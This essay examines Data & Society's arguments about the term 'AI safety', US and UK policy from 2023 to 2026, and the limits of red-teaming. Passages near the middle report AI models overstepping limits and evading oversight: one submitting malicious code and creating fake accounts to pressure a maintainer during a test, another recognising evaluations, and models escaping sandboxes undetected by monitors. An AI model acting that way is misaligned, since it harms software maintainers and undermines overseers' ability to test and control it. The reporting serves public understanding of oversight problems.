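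The idea has support outside the institute. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, the former White House adviser, argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit both current and potential dangers. Their argument treats social analysis as necessary, but not as sufficient. They also noted that companies were investing in the technical agenda while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting Lazar later helped to organise between safety researchers and people working on fairness and accountability.

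Chen (2024), in *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, took the argument further by criticising a Senate plan to base risk rules on what AI systems can do. He wrote that ordinary technologies can cause the same harm as the most advanced ones. That is true of scheduling software or a benefits formula, but not of every danger. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to get through the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but its successors succeeded. For attacks of that sort, a regulator first needs to know what a system can do.

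The institute has also examined red-teaming, a popular technical test in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the flaws. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) draws on a public exercise at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, where over 2,200 people attacked eight language models. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number. Judges accepted about half of the submissions as real vulnerabilities.

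Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure and someone has the resources to fix it. It works badly for contested qualities such as fairness, and it can't serve as a seal of approval. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that the method can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none. These limits affect the harms Data & Society puts first more than some of the dangers it puts later, because people can disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair but usually not about whether a model has broken into a network.

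### Aligned with whose purpose?

Haven's last argument is that systems "can be perfectly aligned with malign purposes of developers or governments", and that no engineering will fix this. They can also serve profit at society's expense, as she thinks social media platforms have done. Because humanity has no single "best outcome", she wants Congress to require developers to consult communities from a system's design to its retirement, even when this means putting public input ahead of business interests.

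She is right that alignment in this sense isn't enough, as the warehouse monitoring example showed, but that doesn't mean anyone can do without it. A community might agree on an excellent purpose and still be unable to make a powerful system pursue it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute says developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended.

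### A benefits system and a frontier model

Haven's five steps apply both to a state buying software to decide who qualifies for benefits and to a company training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. But what the steps require differs between the two.

| Step | Benefits system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | The agency must obey benefits and civil rights law. | Existing law covers many uses, but training and internal use need duties of their own. |
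| Testing and impact assessment | Reviewers check decisions against real cases and see who loses out. | Testers look for dangerous abilities across uses that nobody can list in full. |
| Reporting | The agency publishes denials, appeals and errors. | The developer reports capabilities and incidents, including those before release. |
| Human intervention | A caseworker can overrule the software. | People must spot trouble among many fast actions and still be able to stop the model. |
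| Option not to use | The agency goes back to caseworkers. | One customer's refusal leaves the model available to everyone else. |

A government that had trained investigators, given outsiders access and won the legal power to halt a system would not have to start from nothing with frontier models. Halting a system is also realistic in benefits. Virginia Eubanks describes in *Automating Inequality* (2018), another of Haven's sources, how Indiana automated its welfare applications, denied more than a million in three years and then cancelled the contract. Chen and Metcalf, in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, would go further and keep AI out of benefits decisions altogether, however accurate it is.

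Irreversible harm is a harder problem. Benefits software can also do permanent damage, since a family may lose its home before it wins an appeal. But the state can correct the rule before it hurts many more families. Learning from mistakes fails if the first mistake is a catastrophe. It also works poorly if someone steals or publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall the copies. In such cases, the evidence of safety has to come before the decision to go ahead.

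Testing before deployment also assumes that harm starts with deployment. Benefits software on a test server harms nobody, but a frontier model can do damage while its makers are still evaluating it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July 2026. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm. Assessing the impact on eventual users would not have stopped it, but a secure test environment might have.

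Unlike a benefits formula, which treats test cases and real ones the same way, some AI models consider whether they are being tested. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) also covers this finding.

A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by the model. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

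The natural remedy is to keep monitoring models after release. European regulators did something similar when they began testing cars on the road after Volkswagen had programmed its diesels to recognise laboratory tests. Chen and Metcalf also recommend continuing evaluation in real-world use. But monitoring is getting harder too. 凤凰网科技 reports a test in which researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain them, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, refused to try in 64% of all runs. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is difficult to hide.

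### Who does the technical research?

These gaps lead to the main objection to Haven's programme. A law can require a developer to show that a model behaves the same when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, but the law can't supply a method for showing this, and research on bias in hiring or benefits won't produce one. Somebody has to study how to control advanced models before they are in wide use.

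The policy briefs do not deny this. Chen and Metcalf call technical work such as finding vulnerabilities "necessary for safe AI" and present social analysis as a complement. Oduro and Kneese write that their brief "is not meant to devalue technical interventions". In principle, that answers the objection, but the briefs recommend hiring social scientists and funding research into AI's effects on society, and make no matching proposal for research on control. A reader worried about extinction could agree with everything in them and still think they omit the most urgent work.

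Haven's fifth step offers a better reply than the briefs do. If developers could not release a model, or even run it internally, until they had shown that they could control it, they would have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves. This would require a much stricter law than the ones she had in mind for present harms. The research might also fail, so the government would have to be willing to keep a valuable model switched off until its developer could show control.

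## Opposing, widening and defending the term "AI safety"

Haven's programme needs a public body that can test AI systems. The US government announced one at the start of November 2023, with "AI safety" in its name. Two weeks later, Data & Society's policy director published a warning against the term.

### Autumn 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order covered harms in housing, work and education as well as technical controls on frontier models. The UK's AI Safety Summit opened two days later. In a speech timed to coincide with it, Vice President Kamala Harris asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to individuals and vulnerable communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Around the same time Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The American institute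 was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement and risk standards for AI but can't make companies open their systems to inspection.

Harris's speech made many of the points Haven would make to the Senate five weeks later. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), Data & Society's policy director, accepted that the speech was smart politics, but he still worried that putting every concern about AI under one label would narrow what people could ask for.

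### A community more than a concept

Drawing on a then-unpublished paper, Chen suggested that "AI safety" is perhaps a community rather than a concept. In his view, a well-funded and well-connected group had come to decide the meaning of a term that sounds like a goal anyone could share. He described its members as people who warn of "self-aware machines", some with a business stake in AI and others devoted to effective altruism. The description is a little unfair, since the usual extinction scenario doesn't require self-awareness.

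The paper, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is more careful. They study AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share moral convictions and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came together, and examine four ways the ideas spread: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. An early summary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, says that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims.

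It may help, but it can't settle them, because a forecast made by a close-knit group can still be right. The published version, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, also mostly leaves out parallel communities, so it can't show that safety researchers are more insular than, say, researchers in AI ethics.

The institute's interest in the subject went beyond Chen. Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who directs its AI on the Ground programme, introduced a special issue of the journal First Monday that covered the culture of AI safety. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they wrote that shaping discourse about the AI industry "is itself a form of power", which would be a good reason to argue about the term "AI safety".

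But Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety much more simply, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Studies of biased hiring software and of rogue agents would both qualify. The two philosophers admit that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that don't fit this definition. Chen's description of how people used the term in 2023 is compatible with thinking they should use it differently.

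### Does the Truman analogy hold?

Chen took his main argument from *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. Harry Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence look legitimate. The goal of policy shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, and the prison system eventually grew enormously. Many reformers were left arguing about whether officials had followed fair procedures when they searched, arrested and imprisoned people.

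Chen feared that "safe AI" would work the same way. Activists could demand audits, evaluations and risk reports, but would have little room to challenge the mass collection of data or the decline of workers' power, which he thinks make AI profitable.

This argument is partly convincing. Software that monitors warehouse staff could pass an audit for accuracy and racial bias and still set an exhausting pace. If the law requires only the audit, passing it makes the whole arrangement look approved.

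The comparison with policing is weaker. Truman-era reform strengthened the police, whose violence was part of the problem. A standards agency doesn't strengthen AI companies in the same way, though its approval may lend them some respectability. The word "safety" doesn't always favour the powerful either, and who gains power under a safety law seems to matter more than the law's name. The 1970 law on workplace safety, for example, gave American workers the right to request a government inspection.

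The Senate forums at which Haven spoke led to a 2024 "roadmap". In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) recalls with some irritation that it mostly advised committees to consider various concerns. Congress didn't build the safety bureaucracy that Chen feared, and it didn't pass a federal privacy law either. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

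When the safety agenda retreated, companies found new kinds of data to collect. If the agenda had been crowding out demands for deeper change, its retreat should have made room for them instead. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes firms gathering data from people at work to train AI systems, including robots. A photograph with the article shows factory workers in India wearing head-mounted cameras to record their movements. Investment in robotics start-ups grew by 185% in 2026, to about $10 billion a quarter.

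The administration that dropped the safety agenda also opposed most other regulation of the industry, so the effect of dropping it is hard to isolate. Still, the data extraction Chen worried about has flourished without a safety regime to legitimise it. His analogy is a good warning against settling for audits, but it doesn't show that a safety agenda leads people to settle for them.

### Joining the consortium

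Data & Society did join the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up to help with guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and watermarking AI-generated content. According to *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024), organisations could apply between 2 November 2023 and 15 January 2024, and NIST chose about 200 of more than 600. NIST's first membership list (2024) includes the "Data & Society Research Institute", along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. DAIR and AI Now are not on the list.

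Chen's essay came out during the application period. Within about three months of its policy director's warning about a "techno-bureaucracy", the institute joined a body of that kind.

Five of its staff, not including Chen, had already written to NIST. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024), sent on 2 February, accepts the aim of building "AI safety" methods and asks that affected communities help design them. It warns against relying on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, because a good score is little evidence that a system suits the job it was bought for.

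The same comment partly answers Chen. It argues that the hardest problems in auditing are economic and organisational, above all "who gets to audit whom and under what circumstances". An audit can challenge a company's power if outsiders have a right to the model and data, but NIST could only suggest how such access might work. The comment also overstates how reliably existing practices, such as documenting a model's training and known risks, would reveal novel dangers. Documentation records what testers have found, and they need to know how to look for a danger before they can record it.

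### Asking for a broader safety

On 18 March 2024, Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, led 21 groups in writing to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NIST. The other groups included the American Civil Liberties Union, AI Now, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the technology arm of the main American union federation. Their letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), asks NIST to keep "a broad view of 'AI safety'" that covers every kind of algorithmic harm.

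Much of the letter closely follows Haven's Senate statement, though the signatories add military uses of AI to her five areas of present harm. They accept that novel risks deserve "some attention", but not at the expense of work on existing harms. Data & Society announced the letter as a response to people in industry and government who were focusing on "more speculative 'existential' risks".

The worry about competing priorities is more plausible here than it was for Congress or the public. NIST was facing budget cuts, so hiring specialists to study bioweapons could well have left fewer people to study bias. But the letter gives no figures for how the agency was dividing its staff or money. The letter's criticism of the research on extinction rests on another letter, from the House science committee, which had called findings in the field "often self-referential". That was a fair reason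 to ask for better research, though politicians' correspondence is weak evidence about a whole literature.

In July the institute published a reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). The list is more useful than the letter in one respect, because it suggests how to do safety work differently as well as which harms to include. In one entry, Deb Raji and Roel Dobbe examine real failures of AI systems to see what a well-known technical agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had missed. Another entry, written largely at Google DeepMind, proposes testing a model's capabilities together with how people use it and how it affects wider systems.

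The list also includes a finding by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, of which Haven was then a member, that a narrow view of safety gives "an incomplete view of safe AI systems". The committee wanted the US AI Safety Institute to cover both the engineering of models and broader social concerns. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues appears alongside these constructive proposals, and Data & Society sums it up as describing an effort to create "a monopoly on the global discussion about AI". That description is hard to reconcile with the other entries, or with Harris's speech.

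### A change of mind?

The dates give little support to the view that Data & Society opposed "AI safety" in 2023 and came round to it in 2024. In July 2023, four months before Chen's essay, Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023) argued that minimising AI's risks was necessary but not sufficient. It also called for bans where the harms were too great, limits on job losses and better jobs for the people who do the work behind AI. Chen's essay makes a similar concession: "Of course, AI should be safe."

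A disagreement among colleagues doesn't explain it either, because the letter to Raimondo names Chen as one of two people to contact.

The best explanation is that the two messages were meant for different audiences. Chen was telling fellow advocates not to let safety become their whole programme. The letter went to a standards agency, which could improve tests but had no power to strengthen unions, so it made sense to ask for better tests. But the tactics on the term itself did change. In November Chen advised people who care about present harms to "resist the broad political banner", and by March he was helping 21 organisations to widen the term.

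### From safety to security

The attempt to widen the term had met a setback before the letter went out. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes NIST's first public workshop on the new institute, in November 2023. NIST proposed working groups, including one on Society and Technology. Oduro asked that all the groups also address concerns such as bias and discrimination, since these affect evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not take up the suggestion, and the Society and Technology group became one on Safety and Security.

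This account supports Chen's fear better than the Truman analogy does, because a body devoted to safety gave social questions less room than it had first planned. But it comes from only one participant, and a working group's title doesn't show everything the group does.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included acting as industry's "primary point of contact" and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Oduro objected that the change abandoned the old institute's promise to work with academics and civil society. But she said that getting NIST to address discrimination had been "an uphill battle" under Biden too, and she thought it naive to suppose that the earlier institute had no interest in American dominance.

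CAISI also comes closer to Chen's historical parallel than its predecessor did, even though it dropped "safety", the word he had warned about, from its name. The parallel is closer because a government agency now had the job of defending the companies from foreign regulators.

Oduro also criticised Britain, which had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute earlier that year and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. She saw governments narrowing their research to threats to the state, which leaves out many of the best-documented harms to people. She is right about bias, but the institute largely continued its other safety work. It went on to publish some of the most useful public evidence on whether AI agents can break into networks or evade monitoring, abilities that could hurt ordinary people as well as governments.

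In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a US Commerce Department division called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently CAISI's successor. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Oduro had complained in 2025 that officials' preferred adjective for AI had changed over a decade from "ethical" through "trustworthy", "responsible" and "safe" to "secure". Who can inspect the models and whom the inspectors answer to probably matter more than which adjective officials choose.

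### The 2025 series on tech power

The month CAISI got its name, Data & Society and Tech Policy Press published a series of essays called "Ideologies of Control". In the introduction, *Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy*, Metcalf and Young (2025) argue that technology billionaires around the second Trump administration were using ideas about AI to justify concentrating power. They mainly criticize "the myth of AI's limitless potential", which they say provided an excuse for replacing civil servants with hastily built chatbots. They warn that even a system that doesn't work can serve this purpose. Their argument concerns government and inflated claims for today's products, and leaves open whether more advanced AI could be dangerous.

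In *The Myth of AGI*, an outside contribution, Hanna and Bender (2025) go much further, arguing that AGI has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit themselves. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think this vagueness lets executives promise that a future machine will solve climate change or poverty, which helps them avoid regulation and attract public money now. They see fear of a superintelligence as part of the same fantasy, in which a "robot god" either rescues humanity or destroys it.

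They are right that definitions of AGI are loose and that politicians should distrust promises based on them. But an agent that breaks into computer networks is dangerous however people define AGI, and regulators can set a threshold for that ability without mentioning AGI. Their description of chatbots as word predictors is outdated, as is their earlier claim that language models can't reason.

Hanna works at DAIR and Bender at the University of Washington, so their view of superintelligence can't be attributed to Data & Society just because it hosted their essay. But the institute bears some responsibility for the framing, since Metcalf and Young say they asked contributors to "name and dispel the myths" behind the administration's actions. That invitation was unlikely to attract anyone who considered superintelligence a serious possibility.

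### What the institute said in 2026

The institute's leaders took a different position after the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections. Haven's article, published on 23 November, calls for governance that protects "safety *and* rights" and secures Americans' social, economic and existential future. It lists "taking steps to prevent catastrophic risk" as part of the minimum that Congress must do.

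Haven presents this as continuous with her Senate statement, which is partly true, but she leaves out that she had also called hypothetical threats from AI unfalsifiable. She used to treat preventing catastrophe as something that shouldn't distract Congress, and now treats it as something Congress has to do, though still not as the first priority.

Data & Society's agenda for the new Congress makes this more concrete. According to a French summary by Guillaud (2026), in *Pour une IA au service de l’intérêt public*, the institute wants a safety law for frontier models, with independent tests based on federal standards. It also asks Congress to fund secure shared infrastructure where regulators and outside researchers could examine the models. For chatbots, it wants federal authorities to be able to suspend a system if audits or incident reports reveal serious harm to the public. That would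 turn Haven's option not to use AI into a legal power, at least for chatbots.

Haven's article doesn't discuss the summer's agent incidents or the September appeals from AI executives to slow down. But she writes that companies "will never willingly agree" to rules that threaten their power and wealth, which suggests she would put little faith in a voluntary slowdown. The agenda, as Guillaud summarises it, includes regulation of powerful models but not a pause.

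Other staff kept to the institute's older concerns. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026) asks for more regulatory capacity, a comprehensive privacy law and data access for researchers. Chen told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, that politicians of every kind now promise to restrict AI and data centres, and could present very different policies as "sticking it to big tech". He had worried about "AI safety" in 2023 for much the same reason.

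The new agenda is a fairer test of Chen's old prediction about how a safety agenda ends than the past three years have been. It asks for safety tests for frontier models, limits on the collection of personal data, easier union organising and protection for strikes. If Congress passes only the testing requirements, Chen will have been right.
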